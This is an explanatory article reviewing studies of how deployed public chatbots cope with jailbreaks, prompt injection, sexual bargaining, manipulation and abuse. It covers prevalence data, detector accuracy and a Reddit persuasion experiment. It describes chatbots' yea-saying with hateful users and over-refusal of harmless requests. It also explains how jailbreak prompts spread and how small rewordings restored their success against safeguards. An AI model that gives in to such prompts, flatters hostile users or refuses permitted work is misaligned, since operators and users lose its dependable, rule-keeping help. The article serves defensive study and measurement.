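# How well deployed chatbots resist jailbreaks, obscene prompts and manipulation in public forums

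## What does it mean for a public chatbot to be robust?

A public chatbot is a conversational AI system that strangers can talk to on a website, in an app or on a social network. Operators use these chatbots to answer questions, greet newcomers or keep a discussion going, but some visitors insult the chatbot, ask it for obscene material or try to make it break its operator's rules. Robustness usually means how well a chatbot copes with these visitors.

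Suppose a gardening forum runs a chatbot that greets new members and asks what kind of soil they have so it can suggest plants. One newcomer ignores the question and calls the bot stupid. The bot asks about the soil again. The newcomer offers to describe it if the bot talks dirty to him first.

The exchange involves no technical skill, but it illustrates most of the terms needed here. The bot is a *deployed chatbot*, a system that real users can reach, including its instructions, filters and interface, as opposed to a bare model under test. The site is an *open public forum*, where anyone can address the chatbot, often anonymously, and no moderator watches the exchange as it happens. The newcomer is an *uncooperative user*, a person who does not want the conversation the operator intended, whether from boredom, hostility, curiosity or a wish to misuse the bot. His insult is abuse and contains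 no request. His offer is *sexual bargaining*, a working term for making cooperation conditional on sexual talk or images, or for haggling step by step towards them. This is a form of *manipulation*, which means using social pressure to change what a chatbot will do. Other forms include flattery, false authority and persistence.

### The path of a message

A public chatbot system has up to five parts between what a newcomer types and what stays on the public record, and each can fail in its own way. Few small operators have all five.

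The input filter comes first. It is usually a *classifier*, a separate model that labels messages, for example as sexual or abusive, so that the operator can count or block them. A classifier can mislabel a message, or label it correctly and still miss an attack that its labels don't cover. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors over 1.5 million user messages from 2023, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. One was a list of word patterns for insults, threats and pressure aimed at the assistant, and the other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which labels toxic content. The patterns flagged 31,755 messages, and the classifier flagged only 38.6% of those under any of its categories. An instruction to ignore the rules can be polite, so a classifier that labels toxic content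 may miss it. The classifier also labelled each message in isolation. A filter that does this will struggle with a user who negotiates over several messages, since "the favour I mentioned earlier" looks harmless on its own.

A filter's *precision* is the share of the items it flags that are real cases, and its *recall* is the share of real cases that it flags. Zeng and colleagues had a language model check samples of what their patterns had caught. It judged 61 of 74 supposed jailbreaks to be real, but only 21 of 70 supposed insults. The researchers know much less about recall. A human check of 29 messages that neither detector had flagged found four missed cases.

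A message that passes the filter reaches the model after the *system prompt*, which contains the operator's standing instructions. On the gardening forum, these might tell the model to discuss plants and decline sexual talk. A system prompt can leave gaps, for instance by forbidding obscenity but not flirting. The model may also follow later text instead of the system prompt. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. The model receives the operator's instructions and the user's message as one run of text.

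Model developers try to fix this by ranking instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction a level of authority to settle conflicts between OpenAI, the developers who build on its models, and users. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes with approval a further rule from 2024, that the model must treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information rather than commands. But a model has to learn this ranking and may do so imperfectly. Willison (2026), a software developer, reports on research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell which found that models cannot reliably tell privileged text from a user's.

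Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and NIST distinguishes two ways around that training. An attacker can make the model's tendency to follow instructions work against its tendency to refuse, or put the request in a form the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a less common language. A model can also fail without either technique, by going along with whatever the user has said. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) calls this the yea-sayer effect and distinguishes it from producing harmful content in response to harmless input and from giving unsafe advice in an emergency. The paper cites earlier work in which a bot trained on cleaned data produced less offensive text but still responded badly to abuse.

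An output filter checks the draft reply and substitutes a canned one if a classifier flags it. A filter that receives only the reply cannot catch the yea-sayer effect, in which "I agree with you" is harmless by itself but vile as an answer to a hateful remark. NIST also warns that a detection system may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, in which case the second layer adds less protection than its accuracy suggests. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested three external safeguards on the models of that year, and the best of them lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by only 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1.

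Platform moderation comes last, when people or automated tools remove posts and suspend accounts. They usually act after the chatbot's reply is published, and by then other users may have copied it. Bans also require the platform to know who it is banning. NIST suggests that identity checks may make monitoring and bans more effective, but a forum that lets people join under any name loses most of that benefit.

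### Five kinds of hostile or forbidden input

People call many things an attack on a chatbot. The table sorts them by what the user does and what the bot would have to do to fail.

| Input | On the gardening forum | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request made plainly | The newcomer asks outright for a sexual story | The bot writes it |
| Jailbreak | He wraps the same request in text designed to get round a refusal | The bot writes it |
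| Prompt injection | Another member plants an instruction in a post that the bot summarises | The bot carries out the instruction |
| Manipulation | He flatters the bot, claims to be a moderator, or keeps asking | The bot does what it had declined to do |
| Abuse without a request | He compares the bot to a wheelbarrow | The bot insults him back |

A *jailbreak* is an input meant to make a chatbot produce what its rules forbid. It adds a trick to the plain request. Shen and colleagues found that a model refused a question when they asked it directly, but answered in detail when they put a jailbreak in front of it. Chatbots need to be tested both with and without jailbreaks, because the two tests reveal different faults. Dolly, an open model from 2023, complied in 85.7% of attempts even without a jailbreak, so testing it only with jailbreaks would have revealed almost nothing, because there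 were few refusals to get around.

*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source, such as a user profile or a quoted post, that the system treats as an instruction. The person who planted it may not be part of the conversation, and the user may be the victim. People use the term inconsistently. Simon Willison, who coined it, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025) that many people now apply it to any direct trick on a model, which he would call jailbreaking. NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for instructions from the main user and "indirect" for those that a third party plants. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, from the security vendor Pillar Security, points out that two standard catalogues of AI security risks, from OWASP and MITRE, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. A published total of "prompt injections" may therefore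 include jailbreaks, so readers have to check what was counted.

The other categories also overlap. A user who falsely claims to be a moderator is manipulating the bot, and if he does it to get a forbidden story, he is also attempting a jailbreak. It is therefore sensible to let a message carry two labels, but not to add all the categories together as "abuse". Zeng and colleagues examined 223 messages that the moderation classifier had flagged as harassment or hate but their own patterns had not. Only 18 of them attacked the assistant. The rest were mostly requests for toxic content, such as racist jokes. An operator who counted each of those flags as an attack on the bot would have been wrong more than nine times out of ten.

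These kinds of message also appear at different points in a conversation. In the same data, attempts to force the model's behaviour fell from 1.14% of first messages to 0.53% of second messages, which suggests that people came with a prepared text. Insults and threats rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% by the twelfth, which looks more like growing frustration. A test that stops after one message will therefore catch many of the attempts to force behaviour but few of the insults and threats.

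The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, conversations or users for which the chatbot broke its rules, and it can't be interpreted without knowing which of these was counted. If a user asks twenty times in one conversation and succeeds once, the rate is 5% of attempts and 100% of conversations.

### How a forum differs from a laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers choose the testers or write the prompts, whereas forum users choose which bot to talk to, and different bots attract different users. Zeng and colleagues separated harassment in a user's first message, which arrives before the model has done anything, from harassment after a reply. Across 24 models, the first kind ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% of messages and the second only from 0.34% to 2.26%. Repeated opening messages inflated the gap, but with them removed the first rate still varied roughly fifteenfold between models,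 compared with sevenfold for the second. They conclude that most of the difference between models comes from which users each model attracts. The data do not show which users picked their model and which got one at random, so some people may have tailored their opening to a model they recognised. Even so, a hostility rate measured on a forum depends on the bot's users as well as the bot, and the same bot could have quite a different rate on another site.

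Forum users are also often anonymous. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which anonymity is one of the platform features that influence toxic behaviour. It also notes that nearly all earlier studies of persuasion by chatbots relied on paid participants, who have a reason to stay polite and finish the task. Anonymity makes attacks harder to measure, too. The Arena data have no user identifiers, so nobody can distinguish ten attackers from one attacker with ten conversations, or calculate a success rate per user.

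Forum users also have an audience. A paid tester earns the same for a mild lapse as for a lurid one, but a forum user gets attention mainly for lurid ones. The operator may have to withdraw the bot over such a lapse, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took down its Twitter chatbot Tay after less than a day. There is less evidence for this difference between testers and forum users. Foote and colleagues list thrill-seeking among the known motives for toxic posting, but the people who insult strangers may not be the same people who break chatbots for attention. If this argument is right, an average failure rate understates the operator's problem, because one screenshot of a lurid reply can do more harm than many mild mistakes.

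The fourth difference is copying, which is well documented. The patterns used by Zeng and colleagues flagged 6,403 jailbreak messages, which contained only 2,199 distinct texts; a single template accounted for 191 of them. Between December 2022 and December 2023, Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from forums, chat servers and websites, including one where visitors voted on how well each prompt worked. Most of the 803 contributing accounts shared only one prompt, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days, and one highly effective prompt stayed online for over 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, most of the prompts rarely worked, but changing a tenth of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 0.477 to 0.857. Although those models are no longer in use, it is still true that attempts on a forum are not independent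 of one another, and that a laboratory score starts to go out of date as soon as somebody posts a new trick.

Laboratory tests can make a chatbot look more or less robust than it is in public use. NIST cautions that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can achieve. But a test made up entirely of expert jailbreaks is a poor guide to how a chatbot will perform in a forum where most of the trouble is rudeness from bored users.

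It also matters whether the bot answers in public or in private. A public reply has spectators, and it often draws on a thread where other people could have planted instructions. A private message has no spectators and, if the bot receives only the user's own words, gives third parties far fewer openings. Users can still be hostile in private. In the Reddit experiment of Foote and colleagues, whose bots sent direct messages to consenting users, 21% of conversations contained trolling or hostility, including jailbreak attempts. The bots typically stayed calm, which is encouraging, but these users had no audience, so applying the result to public threads would require further evidence.

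### Keeping the rules and staying useful

A robust chatbot keeps to its stated rules under this kind of pressure while remaining useful. Sexual talk is a failure on the gardening forum but may be the whole purpose of an adult role-play app, so an outsider cannot score either bot without knowing its rules.

Usefulness belongs in the definition because refusal is supposed to be the exception. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires them to obey users and developers except when an instruction falls into specific categories. Those categories call for a refusal or a "safe completion", roughly an answer that stays within harmless limits. Declining a request that the rules allow is *over-refusal*. On the gardening forum, a bot might refuse to tell a member how to kill slugs because the question contains the word "kill".

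The forum's operator might test two bots on 100 messages, of which 40 ask for something forbidden and 60 are ordinary questions about plants. Suppose the first bot refuses all 100, so its attack success rate is 0%. The second complies with two of the forbidden requests, a rate of 5%, and wrongly refuses three of the plant questions. The first bot does better on the forbidden requests, but a program that always prints "I can't help with that" would score just as well. The second bot does better on the plant questions, because it answers 57 of them and the first answers none.

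## How often do users attack or proposition a chatbot, and who are they?

Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of their messages. They studied the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations that people held on Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site between April and August 2023. This gave them 777,453 conversations with 25 models, averaging about two user messages each. Their estimate depends heavily on what counts as mistreatment, and it could be much too low.

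### Two detectors that rarely agree

The first detector looks for word patterns in eight categories. Four cover hostility towards the assistant (profanity, insults, threats and identity hate), three cover pressure on its behaviour (jailbreaks, aggressive demands and false claims of authority), and one covers sexual pressure. In messages longer than 800 characters, a match usually counts only near the beginning or the end, because people paste in stories and code that contain rude words. The second detector is OpenAI's moderation classifier, whose labels came with the dataset. For most comparisons the researchers used only its harassment and hate labels, the closest to hostility.

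The patterns flagged 2.12% of user messages and the harassment and hate labels flagged 1.10%, but these were mostly different messages. Only 3,240 messages were flagged by both, about 7% of those flagged by either. The researchers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The detectors' 97% raw agreement is misleading because both leave nearly all messages unflagged.

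The detectors disagree because one is meant to detect hostility and pressure aimed at the assistant and the other toxic content, and a message can easily contain one without the other. Even in a sample of messages that both detectors flagged, only 35% were hostile to the assistant. Most of the others were erotica or role-play full of swear words.

### How 3.00% becomes 0.90%

The patterns and the harassment and hate labels together flagged 3.00% of user messages. To estimate how many were genuine, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, judge a sample from each group. It accepted a match only if the user was speaking to the assistant in their own voice, which excluded quotations, fiction and translation exercises. The researchers multiplied the size of each group by the share of its sample that the judge accepted. The counts below follow from their published totals.

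| Which detector fired | Messages | Share judged genuine | Estimated genuine messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Harassment or hate labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

The researchers estimate that 13,470 of the 1,498,473 user messages, or 0.90%, were mistreatment, with a sampling uncertainty of 0.82% to 0.99%. They call it mistreatment rather than hostility because about half of the genuine pattern matches were attempts to force the model's behaviour or get sexual content out of it, which a user can do without ill temper.

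The correction also changes which categories are most common. Swearing ranks first in the raw counts, at 0.79% of messages, but the judge accepted only 9 of 78 sampled cases because people mostly swore in stories or about something else. Jailbreaks fall only from 0.43% to 0.35% and sexual coercion from 0.45% to 0.32%, which puts them first and second. The same correction puts genuine insults at less than 0.03% of messages, or about one in four thousand.

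The "sexual coercion" category is broader than its name. Its patterns match real pressure, but also plain requests for explicit stories or role-play and requests that the model act as a romantic partner, so the 0.32% figure is not a rate of sexual bargaining. OpenAI's classifier labelled 2.58% of messages as sexual, but Zeng and colleagues did not check how many of those involved the assistant and how many only asked for fiction. Neither figure separates out the people who proposition the bot itself.

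The estimate of 0.90% has two further weaknesses. One of the researchers relabelled 107 items to check the judge and mostly agreed with it, but profanity was the only pattern category in that check, so the rates for jailbreaks and sexual coercion rest on a language model's labels alone. More seriously, the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the cases that both detectors missed. A sample of 29 unflagged messages contained four such cases, all role-play pressure or solicitation. If that proportion held for all unflagged messages, it would add about 13 percentage points to the estimate. The sample is too small and too narrowly drawn to support that figure, but it shows that the true rate could be several times higher than 0.90%.

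The rate also depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. With every label of the classifier included and no correction, 4.96% of messages and 6.82% of conversations triggered at least one detector.

### Why some models receive more abuse than others

Users sent at least one message labeled as harassment or hate in 7.21% of conversations with fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model, compared with 0.54% for Anthropic's claude-1, about one-thirteenth the rate. The obvious explanation is that the weaker model annoyed people more.

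Zeng and colleagues compared users' first messages with later ones and found that models differed most in the hostility they received before they had said anything. This suggests instead that the differences come from the users each model attracts. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 1.14 for first messages and 0.44 for messages after a reply. The figure for first messages was still 0.88 without duplicated opening texts.

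Developers had trained most of the least abused models to be polite and to refuse harmful requests. Exceptions include chatglm-6b, which had chat training but was still among the four most abused.

The comparison relies on the harassment and hate labels, but few of the messages with those labels attacked anyone in the conversation. In the researchers' combined samples, only about 13% of them were hostile to the assistant. The thirteenfold difference mainly reflects how many visitors wanted toxic text from each model, and such visitors have a good reason to choose a model known for refusing little. This makes it more convincing that the models attracted different users, but the comparison is weak evidence about who gets insulted. If flags drop after a forum operator replaces one bot with another, some users may simply have left.

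### Jailbreaks come early, and apologies precede hostility

Attempts to force the model's behaviour halve after the first message, then partly recover to 0.74% of messages by the twelfth. Hostile language rises over the same period. Zeng and colleagues found that it rose even when they followed only conversations with at least twelve user messages, from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. This rules out the possibility that hostility rises only because polite users leave early.

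They attribute the rise to frustration. That is plausible, but the curve is weaker evidence than it looks because it mostly counts swearing. The profanity patterns matched about nine times as often as the insult patterns, and few of the profanity matches were genuine. A long erotic role-play would produce a similar curve even if the user never became frustrated.

The researchers also examined what the assistant had said just before a hostile message, using 721,020 pairs of a reply and the user's next message. After an apology, 3.16% of the next messages matched the patterns for hostility, compared with 1.66% after other replies. After the researchers adjusted for refusals, hedging, the length of the reply and its position in the conversation, the odds of hostility (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were still 1.56 times as high after an apology. They were 2.19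 times as high when the classifier's harassment and hate labels replaced the patterns. For refusals, the two figures were 1.97 and 1.84. The link with apologies appeared in 20 of the 23 models with enough data.

These figures do not show that apologising makes people angry. A user who is already hostile tends to stay hostile, and when the researchers allowed for that, the figures for apologies fell from 1.56 to 1.25 and from 2.19 to 1.64. Assistants also tend to apologise when something has gone wrong. If a user complains mildly about two bad answers, gets an apology and then starts swearing, the detectors miss the mild complaints, so the statistics cannot separate the effect of the apology from that of the bad answers. In a sample of genuine apologies, 57% came with a refusal or no real answer. The researchers tried to exclude difficult conversations by dropping replies that were refusals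 and, separately, conversations that contained a jailbreak. The association hardly changed, but neither step removes bad answers.

A person whose jailbreak is refused often tries another, and the patterns count the second attempt as hostility too. Some of the hostility counted after a refusal is therefore persistence rather than anger.

Comparing whole models gives the opposite result. Models that apologised more received less hostility (a correlation of −0.47), probably because better-trained models apologise more, frustrate people less and attract calmer users. Zeng and colleagues say that only an experiment, such as one in which the system apologises at random, could show whether apologies affect hostility. Their advice to respond to trouble with a better answer instead of another apology is sensible, but their data do not prove that it works.

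### Rates beyond a model-comparison site

All these figures describe visitors to a site for comparing models. Many came to test the models' limits, so we might expect more jailbreaks there than on a gardening forum. Zeng and colleagues warn against applying their rates to ordinary chatbots, and the models in their data are long out of date.

Logs of ordinary use should be a better guide. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled over two million conversations from six public collections, including WildChat, which contains nearly a million conversations with ChatGPT. The study counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software scored both the user's and the assistant's text as toxic, and as a failed one if it scored only the user's text as toxic. By this definition, 1.6% of the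 conversations were successful jailbreaks and 3.3% were failed ones.

These figures are not attempt rates, because a politely worded jailbreak counts as a normal conversation, and a user who swears and gets a swear word back counts as a successful jailbreaker even if no rule forbade it. The data also doesn't come purely from ordinary use. Nearly half of it is LMSYS-Chat-1M, and some comes from events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

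WildChat is more useful for the trend because its conversations have dates. The toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level, while that of the assistant's replies dropped in June 2023 and mostly stayed down. Creo and colleagues credit updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. If they are right, the chatbot improved while its users' behaviour changed little, although this is evidence about 2023, not current systems. They also compared toxic and normal conversations on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability, and found almost no difference. They conclude that ordinary users' jailbreaks are no more sophisticated than ordinary chat, but given their definition of a jailbreak, it is safer to draw that conclusion only about toxic conversations.

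The numbers are much larger in surveys, which count people instead of messages. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert questioned 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Of these, 231, or about 28% of those who answered the question, said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. Roughly half of the 231 had done so only once.

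The figures of 28% of users and 0.35% of messages are compatible. Someone who uses a chatbot every week may send hundreds of messages a year but needs only one attempt to count as a jailbreaker in the survey. The survey's definition is much broader than a list of jailbreak patterns because it covers any attempt to get past a refusal, including repeatedly rewording a request. Respondents may also misremember or conceal what they did.

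Well over half of the survey's respondents said that a chatbot had never refused them anything. Of the 351 who had been refused, about two thirds had tried to get past the refusal. This is the usual response, at least among regular users, so a bot that refuses harmless requests will cause some of the jailbreak attempts it receives.

The rate also depends on whom researchers recruit. Foote and colleagues recruited Reddit users who had posted toxic comments, which may help explain why 21% of the conversations contained trolling or hostility. An operator can start estimating the rate for a forum by asking which of these groups its members resemble.

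### Why people do it

Grosse and Ebert asked the people who had tried to get past a refusal why they did it. Similar numbers said they were exploring the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertaining themselves (121) or looking for specific information (120), and some gave more than one reason. Two people added other reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other knew that the chatbot had misread the question. A chatbot can't easily distinguish such a person from an attacker.

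About a third of the men in the sample had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, compared with about a sixth of the women. People who rated their knowledge of chatbots highly were also more likely to have tried. Age made no significant difference. In a statistical model that combined these traits, none of them predicted who would attempt a jailbreak, so an operator could not use them to identify likely attackers at sign-up.

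The enthusiasts are a much smaller group. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was weeks old. The researchers started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, security testers, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most of the non-professionals spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack.

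Most interviewees did it mainly for its own sake, and their most common reasons were curiosity and fun. One asked, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about where the technology was heading and wanted to show developers and the public that the safeguards were weak. Others wanted work in the field or enjoyed the attention. One remembered a playful ChatGPT post that about 100,000 people had seen.

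Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but this finding depends heavily on how they recruited their interviewees. People who discuss their attacks openly under a known account are unlikely to have something to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody would have confessed a crime to them. The sample is also mostly male, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners they approached agreed to an interview. The study is good evidence that harmless motives are common among visible enthusiasts, but it cannot show how rare harmful motives are.

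One interviewee distinguished attacks on private chatbots from attacks on bots in public forums. If someone tricks a private chatbot into being rude, only that person sees the result. A bot on social media can mention other people, so an attacker can use it to insult them indirectly, though the motive may be the same in both cases.

People also post their attempts for others to enjoy. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built the 609 test prompts in *RICoTA* from conversations with a social chatbot that Korean users had posted on a Reddit-like site. The users were testing the bot or playing with it, and some tried to "tame" it or draw it into sexual talk. The posts can't be used to estimate how common this is, because people choose which conversations to share. But they suggest that some people who proposition a chatbot are performing for others, and a dull reply may discourage those people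 more than an indignant one.

### Where the jailbreaks come from

Few attackers need to write their own jailbreak prompts, because others share them online. In the collection that Shen and colleagues made in 2023, during the first year after ChatGPT's release, about 79% of the contributing accounts shared only one prompt. One account on the chat platform Discord posted 36 over 250 days and soon adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Readers discussed in the comments whether a prompt worked, which helped its author test it.

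Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 families, more than 90% of which had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the eleven larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that people copy and modify what works and let the rest disappear. The Arena data from the same year fit this explanation, since two thirds of the jailbreak messages there repeated an earlier one word for word.

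Until August 2023, most new prompts appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three quarters came from websites that collect prompts. A family of similar prompts usually reached these websites about 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so an operator who watches only the websites will usually find it late. Some groups tried to keep their prompts private. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to repost theirs in public, and that family took 142 days to reach Reddit.

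Jailbreak prompts were about one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts, but length alone is a poor warning sign. Most were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for role-playing games, because asking a chatbot to play a character is a common way to get around a refusal. A filter that looks for this resemblance will also flag people who only want to play a game. Individual prompts also become outdated quickly. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, reports Inie's view that the wording of an attack seldom works on another model, but the strategy behind it usually does.

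### An abuser who found people on the other side

In 2016, a user who insulted a chatbot was insulting the paid workers who wrote its replies, though most people who insult a chatbot assume that nobody is there to be hurt. The chatbot was Chorus, an assistant that Huang, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) describe running in *Is there anything else I can help you with?* Several workers at a time proposed answers and voted on them, and the user saw the result as messages from a single assistant. In the first month, 59 people held 320 conversations with it.

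One Chorus user sent sexual content, hate speech and threats of criminal acts for nearly three conversations. Judging from the message log, the user seems to have thought Chorus was a machine-learning system. When the user realised that humans were answering, they apologised to the workers, and the rest of the conversation was normal. After workers reported the abuse, the team blocked the account and wrote to the user, who had not replied by the time of publication.

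This is only one person, who may have been embarrassed or afraid of being identified rather than sorry. Still, the abuse stopped without any filter or warning once the user believed a human was reading, which suggests that some users hold back only when they believe this. A chatbot cannot honestly pose as a human to get that effect, but a forum whose moderators read the logs could truthfully tell users that they do. The Chorus case does not show whether people would hold back as much for someone who reads their messages later as for someone who is answering them.

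## What happened when a chatbot talked to hostile Reddit users?

Between August 2023 and April 2024, Foote and colleagues had chatbots talk privately with Reddit users who had recently posted toxic comments, to try to persuade them to behave better. The invitation told users they would be talking to a bot. According to the researchers, the bots stayed calm when insulted and resisted trolling and jailbreaks. Few other studies have exposed an openly labelled chatbot to so many uncooperative users. But the researchers designed the study to examine persuasion, and they did not report how many attacks there were or how many succeeded.

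### How the researchers found hostile users

Foote and colleagues approached the moderators of 58 subreddits, Reddit's self-governing communities, and seven took part. The seven ranged from r/unitedstatesofindia, with 464,000 members, to r/aww, with 37 million. The moderators gave the research software access to their logs so it could find the comments they had removed.

Users qualified for an invitation if moderation had removed one of their comments and Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, also rated that comment as toxic. Perspective estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and the threshold was 0.7 for comments removed by a person and 0.85 for those removed by an automatic tool. Requiring both a removal and a high score reduces false alarms, but it doesn't limit the group to dedicated trolls. In a random sample of ten qualifying comments, several insult another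 user, but one complains about stupid politicians and another is a joke built around a swear word. The researchers also cite earlier work on Reddit in which over two thirds of the accounts that posted extremely toxic content did so only occasionally.

The software sent invitations through modmail, the channel that moderators use to write to members. It randomly assigned people who replied "yes" to a bot or to a control group. The control group heard nothing more, while the others received a direct message from their bot. Participants were not paid. The study's consent page, Communitydata.science's *Chatbot study consent*, explained that the researchers would collect the conversation and the user's public activity on Reddit. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes another experiment, in which people had no such warning.

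The consent page describes a plan to talk with about 2,000 users. The software invited 7,393 people, of whom 893 agreed, and it assigned 553 of those to a bot. The people who dislike bots most may be among the 88% who did not agree. A companion paper, *Reddit Conversation Laboratory*, explains that the software stops writing to anyone whose reply begins with "No" and answers any other unclear reply by asking for a "Yes". If the experiment worked the same way, a user who answered the invitation with an insult never reached a bot and does not appear in the hostility figures.

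### The bots and their instructions

The experiment had two waves, with three bots in the first and two in the second.

| Wave | Group | What the bot did | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2023 | Default | Explained why the removed comment was inappropriate | 106 |
| | Narrative | Did so by telling stories | 98 |
| | Norms | Did so by citing the community's rules and habits | 101 |
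| | Control | No conversation | 91 |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | Productive conversations | Opened by asking what makes online conversations productive | 135 |
| | Not proud | Opened by asking whether the user had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of | 113 |
| | Control | No conversation | 249 |

Each bot had a system prompt that explained the purpose of the study and told it to be kind and empathetic. The prompts, which the researchers print in full, contain no rule about insults, sexual talk or jailbreaks, so the bots' calm must have come largely from the underlying models' training, perhaps helped by the instruction to be kind. With each new message, the model received the whole conversation so far. After fifty messages, the software stopped generating replies and sent a fixed text saying the bot had reached its limit.

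Before the launch, team members posed as problematic users and talked to the bots without knowing which one they had. They then read the transcripts and revised the prompts. The most common fault was that the bots behaved too much alike, so most of the revisions made the persuasive strategies more distinct. The researchers don't report using this stage to measure how easily anyone could break the bots.

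Early participants talked to GPT-3.5 and later ones to GPT-4. The statistical tables list a preview version of GPT-4 separately and show that the model changed within each wave as well as between waves. All these models are now several generations old. The results do not show whether one handled hostility better than another.

### Why hostility fell from 29% to 11%

In some of the 553 conversations, the user agreed to talk but never answered the bot's opening question. Foote and colleagues left these out when they labelled conversations as hostile or reflective. They report only percentages, but their tables and significance test match 78 hostile conversations out of 272 in the first wave (29%) and 20 out of 185 in the second (11%), or 98 out of 457 overall (21%).

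The researchers' examples of trolling and hostility include swearing, dismissing the bot and trying to jailbreak it. Some of this was a reaction to the bot itself. In the first wave, participants repeatedly called it condescending, and one asked whether its real purpose was to make him angry. The bot also always spoke first, often about the user's own bad behaviour, so every hostile message came after something it had said. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, Zeng and colleagues could separate harassment in a user's opening message from harassment after a reply.

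Foote and colleagues tried to fix this in the second wave, and they changed several things at once:

- The invitation asked people to talk about how they interact on Reddit, while the earlier one had mentioned the removed comment.
- The opening question was general. In the first wave, the bot had quoted the removed comment and asked why the user wrote it.
- The system prompt told the bot to be casual and friendly, to avoid being condescending or judgmental, and not to focus on specific comments.
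- The storytelling and rule-citing bots were gone.

The mix of models and the time of year also differed, and the researchers had already been adjusting messages and prompts during the first wave. Any of these changes could have reduced the hostility.

The participants also changed. About 20% of people accepted the confrontational invitation (396 of 1,995), compared with about 9% for the gentler one (497 of 5,398). Someone whose comment has just been removed may accept a message about it in order to argue, and a vague invitation to discuss online behaviour gives that person less reason to reply. In the second wave, about 25% of those assigned to a bot never answered its opening question, compared with about 11% in the first. Some of those who didn't answer might have been hostile if the bot had asked about their comment.

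To isolate the cause, the researchers would have had to send both invitations during the same weeks and randomly assign the old and new bots to the people who accepted each. They didn't, so the fall is only suggestive. The share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34% at the same time, which fits the idea that the new approach annoyed people less, but a different group of volunteers could also explain the rise. Operators can still try a less accusing opening, since it takes almost no effort.

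### Calm bots and users who gave up

Foote and colleagues call the bots "unflappable" and write that the bots never responded in anger or frustration. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the bots "typically" stayed calm, which leaves room for exceptions, but they don't describe any.

One published exchange shows the pattern. The bot asked a user why he had written his comment, and he answered with a slur about the other person's nationality and intelligence. The bot acknowledged that he felt strongly, told him that name-calling was neither productive nor respectful, and offered to suggest better ways of making his point. He accepted with apparent enthusiasm. The bot avoided two possible failures, insulting him back and agreeing with him.

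The evidence that the bots stayed composed is fairly good, at least for these models. Two of the researchers read 150 conversations closely, and the team then labelled all the others in which the user replied, so they would probably have noticed if a bot had started swearing at people.

Many hostile users gave up. The researchers think that people who troll for a reaction quickly got bored with a bot that never gave one. This is plausible, and it fits the motives that people who attack chatbots for fun have described to interviewers. But users may also have stopped replying because they were busy or annoyed by the advice. The paper has no data on why people left and does not compare calm bots with bots that reacted, so it cannot show that the bot's calm drove anyone away.

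Most of the conversations were short. The median was three messages from each side over about 21 minutes, and in roughly three quarters of them each side sent no more than five. Few people can have come near the limit of fifty messages. Manipulating a bot through flattery or persistence takes time, and the experiment contains few conversations long enough to show whether a bot that resists for three messages would still resist at the thirtieth.

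In the four weeks after the original comment was removed, the groups that had talked to a bot did not differ significantly from the control groups in toxicity or in further removals.

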